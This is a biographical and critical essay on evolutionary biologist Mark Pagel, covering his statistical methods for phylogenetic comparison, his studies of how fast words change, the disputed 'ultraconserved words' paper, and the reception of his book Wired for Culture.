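# Mark Pagel: his career in evolutionary biology and his views on thinking machines

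## Education, posts and honours

Mark Pagel (born 5 June 1954 in Seattle) is an evolutionary biologist at the University of Reading in England. He builds statistical models to infer, from living species or present-day languages, what their ancestors were like and how they changed. His book *Wired for Culture* (2012) applied evolutionary thinking to human societies.

Pagel's part in the debate about artificial intelligence is small and rather recent. Each year the website Edge put one question to invited scientists and writers and published their answers. In 2015 it asked what to think about machines that think, and Pagel replied with a short essay, "They'll Do More Good Than Harm". He is a professor of biology, and Edge's profile *Mark Pagel* describes him as a modeller of evolution, with no mention of computing. An evolutionary biologist can explain where drives such as the will to survive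 come from. Living things acquired them through natural selection, which raises the question of whether a machine without that history would have them. Pagel came to this way of thinking indirectly, starting with a doctorate in statistics.

### The University of Washington

Pagel took his doctorate at the University of Washington in 1980 with a thesis titled *Determinants of the Success and Failure of Ridge Regression*. Some biographical accounts give the field as mathematics, but the University of Reading's *Leading evolutionary biologist elected to Royal Society Fellowship* (2011) gives it as mathematical statistics. The thesis title supports Reading's version, since ridge regression is a statistical technique.

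Regression estimates how much each of several measured quantities contributes to an outcome, and it works badly when those quantities rise and fall together. Someone who predicts running speed from height and leg length can hardly separate the two effects, because tall people have long legs. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that the usual estimates are then likely to be unsatisfactory, and proposed adding a small positive number, k, to the diagonal of the matrix used to compute them. The usual estimate is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the predictors and y the outcomes. The ridge estimate is (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. If two predictors on a common scale have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each ordinary estimate is about ten times what it would be with unrelated predictors, and a k of 0.1 reduces that to about 1.3 times. The method also adds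 bias, because it shrinks the estimates as a group towards zero. Whether the lower variance outweighs the bias depends on the size of the true effects, which the analyst does not know, and this is why Pagel's thesis was about the method's success and failure.

His early papers continued his work on ridge regression. In 1981 he published a comment in *Communications in Statistics* on how Hoerl and Kennard had run their simulations, and in 1985 he and Clifford Lunneborg published an evaluation of the technique in *Psychological Bulletin*. Behavioural scientists were interested in ridge regression because their measures overlap so much. Some recommended it strongly, but Pagel and Lunneborg had reservations.

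### Oxford and the comparative method

By the late 1980s Pagel was in the zoology department at Oxford, working on ways to analyse how species are related. This work had a problem in common with ridge regression, which deals with overlapping predictors, except that in zoology the cases themselves overlap because species are relatives. He also taught for a period at Harvard before he settled in England.

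Biologists represent how species are related with a phylogeny, a branching tree that shows their descent from common ancestors. The same kind of tree can represent languages or cultures. The tree matters when biologists test whether two features are linked, because related species may have inherited both from the same ancestor. For example, a biologist might compare 20 species of songbird with 20 species of rodent to test whether feathers are linked to toothless beaks. Every songbird has both features and no rodent has either. If the 40 species were independent trials, chance would produce so perfect a match about once in 138 billion tries. But the songbirds all inherited both features from a single ancestor, and the rodents all inherited the lack of them, so the 40 species amount to one comparison between two lineages. That is weak evidence of a link, since anything else that separates songbirds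 from rodents, such as laying eggs, would match just as well. The two features also don't always occur together, since turtles have toothless beaks but no feathers.

In Pagel's work, the comparative method means testing ideas about evolution by comparing many species or cultures while allowing for their shared ancestry. The researcher looks at changes along the branches of the evolutionary tree instead of counting the species at its tips. If toothless beaks had appeared on a dozen separate branches, each time soon after feathers, the case for a connection would be strong, because each appearance would be fresh evidence. One weakness of the method is that the tree and the features attributed to long-dead ancestors are both estimates. Much of Pagel's later statistical work deals with that uncertainty.

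With Paul Harvey, an Oxford zoologist, Pagel wrote *The Comparative Method in Evolutionary Biology* (1991), the book that made his name. Its standing in the field is hard to judge from his biographies. The University of Reading called it standard reading in 2011, but the Santa Fe Institute's profile *Mark Pagel* contains almost the same sentence, so the two count as one opinion. The University of Glasgow calls the book a classic in its biography of him, which appears in the Gifford Lectures' *Mark Pagel*. The wording differs, but speakers' biographies are usually favourable. The Royal Society's reasons for electing him, given below, are better evidence.

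In 1994 Pagel extended the method to people. He and his partner, the anthropologist Ruth Mace, published "The Comparative Method in Anthropology" in *Current Anthropology*. (*Nature* featured the couple in "Love in the lab", a June 2014 article on scientific collaborators.) Anthropologists had known since the 1880s that societies make poor independent data points. Francis Galton raised the objection when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred peoples. Two neighbouring societies may share a custom because both inherited it from a parent society, or because one took it from the other. Mace and Pagel proposed to treat cultures much as biologists treat species, by placing them on a tree and counting how many separate times a custom changed. The analogy is imperfect because societies borrow from each other far more freely than species do, and the more they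 borrow, the less accurately a tree describes their history.

### Replicators and cultural evolution

The step from species to societies depends on the idea of a replicator, a term that Richard Dawkins made familiar in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A replicator is anything that is copied with occasional changes, so that some versions can spread more than others. Genes are the standard example, but words have much the same properties. Children learned the Latin *aqua* from their parents, each generation pronounced it a little differently, and the word became *acqua* in Italian, *agua* in Spanish and *eau* in French. Words also compete, as when *dog* replaced *hound* as the general English word for the animal.

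The Reading Evolutionary Biology Group's profile *Mark Pagel* describes his work as treating language as "a culturally transmitted replicator". Pagel (2017), in *What is human language, when did it evolve*, argued that languages evolve in many of the ways species do, so researchers can use them to trace recent human history and to study how culture changes among peoples with related languages. Cultural evolution is the broader process by which ideas, skills and customs change as people copy, alter and choose among them. It requires no genetic change and can be much faster than genetic evolution, because people can learn a skill from anyone they meet but inherit genes only from their parents. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Mark Pagel FRS*, Pagel holds that cultural evolution has done as much as genetic evolution for human survival and prosperity.

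### Reading and the Santa Fe Institute

Pagel moved from Oxford to Reading in 1998 and has stayed there. His laboratory has been small. The staff list of the Reading Evolutionary Biology Group has two lecturers under him, Andrew Meade and Chris Venditti, along with a postdoctoral researcher and a research technician who is also his assistant. Former members include Quentin Atkinson, who went to the University of Auckland, and Daniel Barker, who went to St Andrews.

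In 2002 Oxford University Press published the *Encyclopedia of Evolution*, with Pagel as editor-in-chief. It has 370 original articles in two volumes, and its contributors include Richard Dawkins, Stephen Jay Gould and Jane Goodall. It is to Pagel's credit that both Dawkins and Gould wrote for him, since they had argued in print for years about how evolution works. *American Libraries* listed the encyclopedia among its outstanding reference sources for 2003.

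He also has a long connection with the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. These systems, such as cells or economies, have many interacting parts, and their behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. The institute has few resident researchers and relies on a large external faculty who keep their main jobs elsewhere.

Pagel's biographies differ on his role at the Santa Fe Institute. The University of Reading listed him as an External Professor in May 2011, as does the World Economic Forum's *Mark Pagel*. Falling Walls' *Mark Pagel*, a 2013 speaker page for a science conference in Berlin, lists him as a member of the institute's Science Board. Both are probably right. An external professorship is a research affiliation, while the board's work is closer to oversight. The institute's *Science Board Symposium April 09*, the agenda of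 a board meeting, includes talks on current research, a session on research strategy and a closed business meeting. It also lists the physicist Murray Gell-Mann as a distinguished fellow, a trustee and a member of the Science Board, so one person could hold several positions at once.

It is uncertain when Pagel's connection with the institute began. Its profile of him presents his 2007 theory of why some words change faster than others as his most recent work. The profile therefore seems to date from about 2008, and the appointment is probably at least that old. The institute still listed him as an External Faculty Fellow in May 2026.

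Pagel's publications give a better idea of his work at the Santa Fe Institute than his titles do. The University of Reading's staff page *Mark Pagel* lists among his international collaborators Tanmoy Bhattacharya, of the institute and Los Alamos, and Daniel Hruschka, a postdoctoral fellow at the institute in 2009. The three co-wrote, with others, a 2015 paper in *Current Biology* on regular sound changes in languages. Pagel has also studied how networks of interacting proteins assemble and why they tolerate damage, a typical subject for the institute.

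### The Royal Society and later

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of science, elected Pagel a Fellow in May 2011. According to Reading's announcement, the Society was then choosing 44 Fellows a year from more than 700 candidates, all proposed by existing Fellows. Its citation, unlike a speaker's biography, is therefore a judgement by scientists who could compare his work with that of other candidates.

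The citation credits him with showing how biologists can combine phylogenetic trees with knowledge of species' features to "reconstruct the evolutionary past". It also credits his new statistical models with solving outstanding problems in the evolution of traits and with influencing how biologists and anthropologists work and which questions they test. It lists the subjects he studied with these models as how species form, how they adapt, whether evolution proceeds in bursts (the "punctuational" evolution for which Gould had argued) and, last, how human cultures and languages evolve. The Society honoured him mainly for his methods. The citation was written before *Wired for Culture* and well before the Edge essay, so it is not an endorsement of either.

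He chaired one of the Society's panels from 2012 to 2017 and served on its Grants Committee from 2019 to 2024.

Around the time of the election, the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research, gave Pagel £1.8 million for a five-year project on the evolution of human languages. (His staff page gives the figure as £2 million, perhaps because the council makes its grants in euros.) The project aimed first to reconstruct the history of language back to between 15,000 and 20,000 years ago, much further than most linguists think possible, and in the longer term to work out how all of the roughly 7,000 living languages arose. The grant and the book raised his public profile considerably. He gave a TED talk on language in 2011 and attended the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2013. In 2019 he delivered the Gifford Lectures, an old Scottish series on natural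 theology, at the University of Glasgow on the themes of *Wired for Culture*.

Pagel turned 72 in June 2026. The Royal Society lists him as Professor and Head of Evolutionary Biology at the University of Reading, and the university lists him as Professor of Evolutionary Biology and Director of the Evolution Laboratory.

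## His statistical methods, and what they showed about languages

Pagel's best-known statistical method, published in 1994 in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, tests whether the state of one trait affects how fast another evolves. It applies to traits that a species either has or lacks. The method is meant to count evidence from related species correctly. For example, comparing songbirds with rodents gives only one piece of evidence, however many species of each a biologist includes.

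### The 1994 test

Females of some primate species advertise when they are fertile, for instance with a coloured swelling. Females mate with several males in some species and with only one in others. A biologist might suspect the two traits go together, since advertising makes more sense where there are several males to attract. Meade and Pagel (2025) use these traits to demonstrate the test in *BayesTraits V5*, the manual for their laboratory's software.

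Each trait is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, with advertisement as the first digit. Every species is then in one of four combined states: 00, 01, 10 or 11. The two digits practically never change at the same instant, so a lineage goes from 00 to 11 through 01 or 10. This leaves eight possible changes, each with its own rate, or probability per unit of time.

| Change | Independent model | Dependent model |
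|---|---|---|
| Advertisement appears | α₁ | q₁₃ with one mate, q₂₄ with several |
| Advertisement disappears | β₁ | q₃₁ with one mate, q₄₂ with several |
| Multi-male mating appears | α₂ | q₁₂ without advertisement, q₃₄ with it |
| Multi-male mating disappears | β₂ | q₂₁ without advertisement, q₄₃ with it |

The subscripts number the four states in order, so q₁₃ is the rate of change from 00 to 10. The independent model has four rates because neither trait affects the other. The dependent model has eight, and becomes the independent model when the two rates in each row are equal.

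For any set of rates, the software calculates a likelihood, which is the probability that evolution along the tree would have produced the states of the living species. The ancestors' states are unknown, so the calculation adds up the probabilities of all the possibilities. The software then searches for the rates with the highest likelihood.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the best log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of the likelihood) is −40 for the independent model and −33 for the dependent model. The data are then about 1,100 times as probable under the dependent model. That alone proves little, because a model with extra rates always fits at least as well. The test therefore doubles the difference in log-likelihood, 2 × (−33 − (−40)) = 14, and compares the result with the values expected if the traits were independent. Those values approximately follow a chi-squared distribution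 with four degrees of freedom, one for each extra rate. They exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time and reach 14 about 0.7% of the time, so the biologist would reject independence.

Biologists usually call this correlated evolution, although the phytools blog's *R function for Pagel's 1994 correlation method* (2014) points out that "dependence" may be the better word. One trait's evolution can depend on the other without the reverse being true. The rates also give some idea of the order of events. If q₁₃ is much higher than q₁₂, lineages with neither trait tend to acquire advertisement first.

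All of this assumes that the tree is known, but it rarely is. In one sample of trees that comes with the software, the group made up of sheep, goats, cattle, buffalo and pronghorn appears in only 58% of the trees. Meade and Pagel's later, Bayesian version of the test therefore averages over many trees and rate values. For the primates they used 500 trees, and the averaged log-likelihoods were about −46.67 for independence and −41.62 for dependence. Doubling the difference gives 10.1. On the scale Meade and Pagel use, anything above 10 is very strong evidence, so the primate result is only just above the threshold, and it varies a little from run to run.

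### Changes that happened only once

The test has a serious weakness. It can give a significant result when the evidence comes from a single ancient change, as Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn described in 2015 in *The unsolved challenge to phylogenetic correlation tests for categorical characters*.

The songbirds and rodents again show why. A tree of 40 species has 78 branches. Suppose that feathers and toothless beaks each appeared once, both on the branch leading to the songbirds. Under the independent model, the two changes fell on the same one of 78 branches by coincidence. The dependent model fits better because it lets toothless beaks follow quickly once feathers exist, but the evidence is still a single comparison. The dependent model can also fit better when one trait appears once and a second trait then comes and goes many times among the descendants for an unrelated reason.

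Boyko and Beaulieu address this problem in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*. They report Maddison and FitzJohn's finding that Pagel's test almost always indicates strong evidence of correlation when single events deep in time can explain the data. The test was also the most widely used method of its kind, so some published correlations probably rest on a single event.

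Boyko and Beaulieu trace the false results to the independent model, which assumes that each trait evolves at the same rates everywhere on the tree. If a trait changes faster in one group, the dependent model can fit the data better simply because its extra rates absorb the difference. They propose a hidden Markov model, which adds an unobserved state, such as "fast" or "slow", so that rates can vary across the tree even when the traits are independent. This makes the comparison fairer and sharply reduces the support for false correlations.

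Pagel's software also includes a 14-parameter model in which lineages switch between dependent and independent evolution. The manual warns that a significant result is not necessarily evidence of correlated evolution, because the dependent part of the model may only be detecting a change in rates. More flexible models reduce false positives, but they can't make up for a lack of repeated changes in the tree, so a biologist who uses the test still has to look at the tree and count the separate changes.

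### Brain size and other measured traits

Pagel devised lambda, a number that shows how far shared ancestry predicts similarity in measured traits such as body weight. Lambda multiplies the similarity that the evolutionary tree predicts between each pair of species. When lambda is 1, related species are as similar as they would be if the trait had changed by a random walk along the tree's branches. When it is 0, shared ancestry doesn't predict similarity in the trait, and the analyst can ignore the tree.

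Pagel is still working on such methods. Pagel and Meade (2025), in *Trait macroevolution in the presence of covariates*, studied brain size in 1,504 species of mammal. Large mammals have large brains, so a lineage whose brain grew may simply have grown all over. Their model separates the two:

Yᵢ = α + β₁Xᵢ + β₂Xᵢ² + Σₖ βᵢₖΔtᵢₖ + eᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the logarithm of brain size in species i, Xᵢ is the logarithm of its body size, and α is the estimated starting value at the root of the tree. The sum adds up any directional shifts (rises or falls larger than a random walk would produce) on the branches between the root and the species. The last term is the remaining random variation, which the model allows to widen or narrow in parts of the tree. The software estimates the number of shifts, rather than having the analyst choose it in advance, by trying to add and remove them. Each shift has to improve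 the fit enough to overcome a penalty.

When Pagel and Meade analysed brain size alone, they found 244 directional shifts. After allowing for body size, they found only 68, 44 of which had not appeared in the first analysis. In 13 cases relative brain size changed in the opposite direction to absolute brain size. These counts depend partly on the penalty and on the priors, the assumptions about plausible values that a Bayesian analysis starts from. Meade and Pagel call priors "the soft underbelly of Bayesian analyses". The paper uses the brain data to illustrate the method, and doesn't explain why any particular lineage became brainier. A change that happened only once is less of a problem here than in the 1994 test, because the model is used only to infer that the change occurred.

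### From species to cultures

Mace and Pagel applied the comparative method to human societies in the same year as the test. Biologists build their trees mainly from genes, but genes are not always a good guide to cultural history, because two peoples can intermarry and still keep different customs. Languages are often a better guide, because people generally learn their language from the community that teaches them its customs. The family tree of languages is therefore a rough record of which societies split from which.

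Counting changes of custom on that tree partly answers Galton's objection. Ten societies that inherited a custom from one parent society count as one case, while a society that took it from a neighbour counts as a new change. But the method can mislead when societies borrow several customs together. If three societies each adopt both cattle and rules of inheritance from cattle-keeping neighbours, they count as three linked changes, even though the two customs may have spread together only because those neighbours happened to have both.

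In 2003, Clare Holden and Ruth Mace applied Pagel's test in this way to cattle-keeping and matrilineal descent, in which people trace kinship through the mother. They placed 68 Bantu-speaking and related African peoples on a language tree and found that matrilineal societies that acquired cattle tended to give up matrilineal descent. In *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* (2016), Pagel lists other questions researchers have studied with language trees, including the spread of dairying, changes in political structure and the age of fairy tales.

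A tree can also change conclusions about the grammar of an ancestral language. Indo-European is the family that includes most languages of Europe and northern India. Statistical models that use its tree indicate that the common ancestor put the verb last ("I the ball kicked"), as did Hittite and Sanskrit, which branched off early. A simple count of the languages might suggest instead that the ancestor put the verb between subject and object, because English ("I kicked the ball") and many others in the family do. Linguists had already concluded by other means that the ancestor put the verb last, which is some reassurance that the approach works.

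### How fast words are replaced

Two words are cognate if they descend from the same ancestral word. The words for *two* are cognate in all the Indo-European languages, while the words for *bird* come from many sources. Nothing about the sound of *two* would make it last longer, so Pagel, Quentin Atkinson and Andrew Meade looked for an explanation in how people use words. They published their answer in *Nature* in 2007.

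They started with 200 basic meanings in 87 Indo-European languages. The meanings came from the Swadesh list, a standard set that almost every language has words for, such as body parts, family members and low numbers. For each meaning they recorded which languages had cognate words, placed this on a tree of the languages, and estimated how often an unrelated word had replaced the old one. They then compared these rates with how often people use the words in large collections of English, Spanish, Russian and Greek.

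The rates of replacement differed about 100-fold. *Dirty* changed fastest, at roughly nine replacements per 10,000 years. At that rate, a word has a half-life of about 770 years, meaning an even chance of surviving that long. Number words and pronouns were among the slowest. Frequently used words changed more slowly, and frequency of use accounted for about half of the variation in rates. One plausible reason is that a speaker who invents a new word for *two* will confuse people far more often than one who invents a new word for *dirty*.

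A test on ancient texts suggests that the rates are useful within Indo-European. Pagel and three colleagues compared the 200 words in Modern Greek, the Greek of Homer's *Iliad* and Hittite, and calculated which date for the *Iliad* best fitted the pattern of cognates. Pagel reports that they got about 762 BCE, which agrees with the mid-eighth-century date that many classicists prefer on other grounds.

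The support for frequency as a general cause is weaker. FORRT's *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication, in which Pagel and Meade themselves showed that the words for one to five also change slowly in the Bantu and Austronesian families. That confirms part of the pattern but doesn't test frequency across the vocabulary. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* examined a wider vocabulary, with 1,147 pairs of words from Latin and Spanish and 1,231 from ancient and modern Greek, and found only a weak negative correlation between how often people use a word and how much it changed. Its result is not directly comparable with that of the 2007 paper, since it scored changes of sound as well as borrowing and followed two lines of descent rather than 87 languages.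 Still, one would expect a stronger effect if frequency had the law-like influence that the 2007 paper proposed.

### The ultraconserved words

If some words change very slowly, they might preserve traces of languages much older than Indo-European. Most words don't last long enough for this. A word with a half-life of 2,500 years has a 1 in 64 chance of surviving for 15,000 years in one line of descent, and about a 1 in 4,100 chance of surviving in two separate lines. For a word with a half-life of 15,000 years, the chances are 1 in 2 for one line and 1 in 4 for two.

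In *Ultraconserved words point to deep language ancestry across Eurasia* (2013), Pagel, Atkinson and colleagues applied this reasoning to seven language families: Indo-European, Uralic, Altaic, Dravidian, Kartvelian, Chukchi-Kamchatkan and Eskimo. Some linguists had already proposed that all seven descend from one ancestor. For each meaning on the Swadesh list, the team took proto-words, linguists' reconstructions of words in a family's ancestral language, from the online Languages of the World Etymological Database. The database's compilers had also judged which proto-words were cognate between families.

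The team found 23 meanings with cognate proto-words in at least four of the seven families. They include *thou*, *I*, *who*, *mother*, *fire*, *ashes*, *worm* and *to spit*. Meanings that people express more than once per 1,000 words of everyday speech were seven to ten times more likely to show such deep ancestry. The team used the cognates and the rates of change to build a dated tree with a root about 14,450 years ago, soon after the last ice age.

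The linguist Michael Dunn wrote that month in The Conversation's *Thinking the unthinkable* that the paper had upset historical linguists around the world. Sally Thomason gave the most detailed criticism, in Language Log's *Ultraconserved words?* (2013). She said she was not qualified to judge the statistics, and attacked the data. Linguists normally show that languages are related by finding regular correspondences, such as the Latin *p* that matches an English *f* in *pater* and *father*. After 5,000 to 9,000 years, too few correspondences survive to be reliable, and any true cognates that may survive will probably no longer look alike. In only about 2,000 years, Latin *aqua* has become French *eau*, which is pronounced as a single vowel. Pagel's rates measure how long a word lasts before another replaces it, and a word can last a very long time while its sound changes beyond recognition.

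Thomason also looked up the 23 words in the database's reconstruction of Altaic. Only two had a single proto-word. Most had between two and seven, and the team had used the one that the database proposed as cognate with other families. This is partly circular, because the team chose evidence for a relationship partly by whether it fitted that relationship. It also makes chance matches more likely. For example, if each candidate had a 5% chance of resembling a word in another family, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of five did. Some of the database's compilers believed in an ancient superfamily, and she suspected that this had influenced their reconstructions.

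Altaic is a proposed family that joins Turkic, Mongolic and Tungusic, usually with Korean and Japanese. Many specialists doubt that it exists. *Structural Phylogenetic Signal Fails at Deep Time*, from July 2026, describes the wider version as still contested and cites a comparison of more than a hundred languages and dialects that could not confirm even the traditional version.

Thomason's count of the words surviving in English is one of her weaker points. She counted only six or seven of the 23, leaving out *I*, *thou*, *who* and *what*, which standard etymologies also trace to the Indo-European ancestor. In *Review of Pagel et al. 2013* (2013), Jaakko Häkkinen made a narrower objection that is harder to answer. He argued that the statistical method can never reliably identify any particular word as inherited from the supposed ancestor. At most it shows that common words appear in the proposed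 cognate sets more often than rare ones.

Pagel, Atkinson and colleagues answered two published letters in *Reply to Mahowald and Gibson and to Heggarty* (2013). In one letter, Kyle Mahowald and Edward Gibson had suggested that common words are short, and that short words are more likely to resemble each other by chance. They reported a correlation of −0.24 between the length of modern English words and the number of families that shared a cognate. Pagel and his colleagues replied that the length of English words was irrelevant, and that the critics would have to show that linguists were more likely to judge short proto-words cognate because they were short. Pagel's group dismissed the other letter, by the linguist Paul Heggarty, as providing no evidence.

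The answer on word length is fair, since the study compared proto-words and not English ones, but it puts the burden of proof on the critics and doesn't address Thomason's complaint about how the team chose the proto-words. The list of 23 words also contains no number words, although *two*, *three* and *five* are among the slowest to change in Indo-European. Rates from one family are therefore an imperfect guide to which words last in others, and the method depends on their being a good guide.

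Some linguists were less hostile. William Croft, quoted by EarthSky (2013), thought the paper probably wouldn't convince most historical linguists but might soften their resistance somewhat. Even Thomason, in a comment under her Language Log post, wrote that linguists might yet find enough regular correspondences to support a relationship among some of the families, if they first reconstructed each family's ancestral language reliably.

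## Wired for Culture and the claim that humans are mainly copiers

Pagel's work on languages treats words as replicators that people pass on by learning. In *Wired for Culture* (2012), he extended the idea to everything else a society hands down, including its tools, marriage rules and gods. Norton published the American edition on 7 February with the subtitle *Origins of the Human Social Mind*, and Allen Lane published the British edition on 1 March with the subtitle *The Natural History of Human Cooperation*.

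Pagel calls culture "a second great system of inheritance" alongside the genes, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Wired for Culture*. A wildebeest can live only where its genes suit it, but people can move into a desert and learn how to survive there. In the University of Reading's *Culture not genes drives humans forward* (2012), Pagel gives the example of the first people to walk out of Africa into Arabia, who made shelters, dug for water and domesticated camels. (People domesticated camels only about 3,000 years ago, long after that migration.) Once people depended on what their group knew, those who were good at living in groups did better. Pagel attributes human sociability, language and morality to this, along with some of the differences in talent between individuals.

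### Visual theft and language

Learning by watching creates a problem that Pagel calls "visual theft". If I can see which lure you use, I can catch the fish before you do, without having to work out the best lure myself. Everyone then has a reason to hide their best ideas.

In extracts from *Wired for Culture* (2012) published in The Marginalian, Pagel describes two options that humans faced from about 200,000 years ago. They could have retreated into small family groups, so that knowledge benefited only relatives. But small groups produce fewer ideas and are more vulnerable to bad luck, and Pagel thinks people who chose this might still be living like Neanderthals. The other option was to work out rules for sharing goods and ideas with people outside their close family.

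Language made those rules workable. In his 2011 TED talk, *How language transformed humanity*, Pagel imagines someone who makes good arrowheads but can't make the shafts. The arrowhead-maker puts a pile of arrowheads in front of a shaft-maker who has hardly any language. The shaft-maker takes them for a gift and walks off, and a fight follows. With language, the two could have agreed to split the finished arrows equally. The story shows that language makes bargains much easier, but not that trade is impossible without it. Herodotus describes Carthaginians who left goods on an African beach and withdrew while the local people set out gold, each side waiting until the other was satisfied. Those traders could talk among themselves, so the case limits Pagel's claim but doesn't refute it.

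Pagel calls the groups that resulted "cultural survival vehicles", by analogy with Dawkins's description of bodies as vehicles for genes. He also thinks groups use their languages to keep outsiders from eavesdropping. By his count, New Guinea has 800 to 1,000 languages, some spoken less than a mile apart. But many people there speak several, so a separate language is a weaker barrier than he suggests.

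### The reviews

Reviews ranged from warm to hostile. Peter Richerson, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of cultural evolution, reviewed the book for *Nature*. The book's publisher, Penguin (2013), quotes his most favourable line, that it was "the best popular science book on culture so far". The philosopher Julian Baggini began his February 2012 review, The Guardian's *Wired for Culture by Mark Pagel*, by suggesting that the search for a sharp line between humans and other species may be futile. He nevertheless credited Pagel with showing that humans have in abundance some capacities that other animals have only in traces.

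The sharpest criticism from a specialist concerned group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it outcompete groups that don't. David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist and a leading advocate of the idea, liked the book. But in *Forget fittest, it's survival of the most cultured*, Wilson (2012) complained that Pagel relied on group selection while claiming to reject it. Pagel had written that groups without certain cultural forms could find themselves competing with groups that had them, which Wilson called group selection "pure and simple".

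Pagel usually explains cooperation by its benefits to the individual, through returned favours and a good reputation. He also criticised a standard piece of evidence against this view, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. People often make generous offers to anonymous strangers, which some researchers attribute to group selection. Pagel replied that people play safe in case they aren't really anonymous. Tyler (2012), a writer on cultural evolution, found this convincing in a generally mixed review, *Pagel, Wired for Culture (review)*. Pagel's reply weakens one argument for group selection, but it doesn't answer Wilson, who was objecting to Pagel's own reasoning.

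The neuroscientist Steven Rose (2012) was much harsher. In his *Times Higher Education* review, *Wired for Culture*, he accused Pagel of holding two contradictory theories. In one, culture helps people to pass on their genes. In the other, it consists of memes, units of culture that spread from mind to mind for their own benefit and may harm their hosts, as a virus does. The two are not strictly contradictory, because most memes could be useful and a few harmful, but a theory that allows both can explain any custom after the event. Rose also thought that Pagel had missed one of the best explanations of human sociability, that mothers share the care of their children with others.

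### The chimpanzee that washes clean dishes

Pagel's account depends on social learning. In *Infinite Stupidity*, a talk that Edge published on 15 December 2011, he defined it as both learning complex new behaviour simply by watching and imitating others and understanding why they do it. He thinks only humans can do both. You can teach a chimpanzee to wash dishes, he said, but it will wash a clean dish as readily as a dirty one, because it is working for a banana.

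This example doesn't test the first part of the definition, because an animal taught with bananas is learning from rewards. It is also a weak test of the second part, because washing clean dishes is sensible if any washed dish earns a banana, and a person paid by the dish might do the same. Experiments can even give the opposite result. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children still copied them.

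Pagel's account of human copying is also hard to reconcile with his definition. Later in the talk he says that someone who wants a better spear can copy a good one "without having to understand why". The two statements are consistent only if he means that the copier understands what the spear is for but not what makes it fly well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, copying whoever is most successful can improve a tool even when nobody knows why it works, but experiments have not ruled out a role for causal reasoning.

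In the TED talk Pagel went further and said that chimpanzees lack social learning, and would still be cracking nuts with the same rocks in a million years. Later experiments count against the first claim. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released food. To get the food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill, all after watching a successful performance at least nine times.

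*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result with a two-step puzzle box. Colonies without a demonstrator never opened it in 12 or 24 days, but five of 15 bees paired with a trained partner learned how. In both experiments, however, humans supplied the invention, and neither tested whether the animals would improve on it. Pagel's main claim is that other animals pick up the odd behaviour from each other, but only humans choose the best version and build on it.

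Some evidence goes against this too. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared chimpanzees' tools with genetic signs of past migration. Where one site had a complex set of tools and another had a simpler version, females had moved between the two, which suggests that chimpanzees built the complex set from the simple one. The researchers found only a few such cases. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that other animals' cultures also accumulate changes, and that human culture stands out because what it can produce seems unlimited. Pagel's "unbridgeable gap" therefore fairly describes the results of human culture, but probably not the ability to learn from others, and Baggini's remark about abundance and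 traces fits the evidence better.

### Why copying pays

Pagel's main argument in "Infinite Stupidity" is that over 200,000 years selection favoured people who were good at copying over people who were good at inventing, because inventing takes time and energy and most attempts fail. Someone who watches several spear-makers can copy the best design and go hunting. Pagel supports this mostly by appealing to experience. Few of us have invented anything that others wanted to copy, and we tend to choose a mortgage or a car by doing what everyone else does. That could reflect an evolved instinct, but people could also copy because they would rather spend their time on other things.

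The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that the advantage of copying also has a limit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that behaviour suited to current conditions brings a benefit of 10, and that working it out for oneself uses up 2 of that. Inventors then always get 8. Copiers avoid that loss, but conditions change from time to time, so what they copy may be out of date. While copiers are rare, nearly everything they copy still works, and they get almost 10. As they spread, they increasingly copy each other's outdated habits. Once only 80% of copied behaviour still works, copiers also get 8 and lose their advantage. The population ends up with a mixture of inventors and copiers.

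Pagel accepts the conclusion but reaches it differently. In *You are not as clever as you think*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay first published in 2018, he writes that groups with some innovators would outcompete groups with none, so at least some of us will be innovators. This is again the sort of argument Wilson called group selection, while Rogers's version needs only competition between individuals.

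### Larger groups and the internet

Pagel then argued that larger groups need proportionally fewer inventors. If a band of 25 people needs five inventors (20%), a tribe of 150 can manage with the same five (about 3%), because language lets everyone learn of each invention. The internet extends this sharing to the whole world, and Pagel worried that people were becoming "docile copiers" just when a crowded planet needed more invention. In a later talk, which Falling Walls' *How Evolutionary Biology Explains Creativity* summarises, he predicted that innovation would soon become scarcer.

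Invention doesn't have to decline when a smaller share of people are inventors. If only one person in 10,000 were inventive, a world of eight billion would still have 800,000 inventors. The writer Nicholas Carr raised this point in the comments under *From hunter-gatherer to cutter-paster*, his post about the talk on his blog Rough Type. He asked whether it matters that a smaller percentage of people are creative if there are far more people and they share ideas far more easily. Research on cultural evolution suggests that population size helps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that larger populations produce more variety, offer more people to learn from and are less likely to lose what they know. Its example of loss is Tasmania, where people seem to have given up complex tools after changes in their population.

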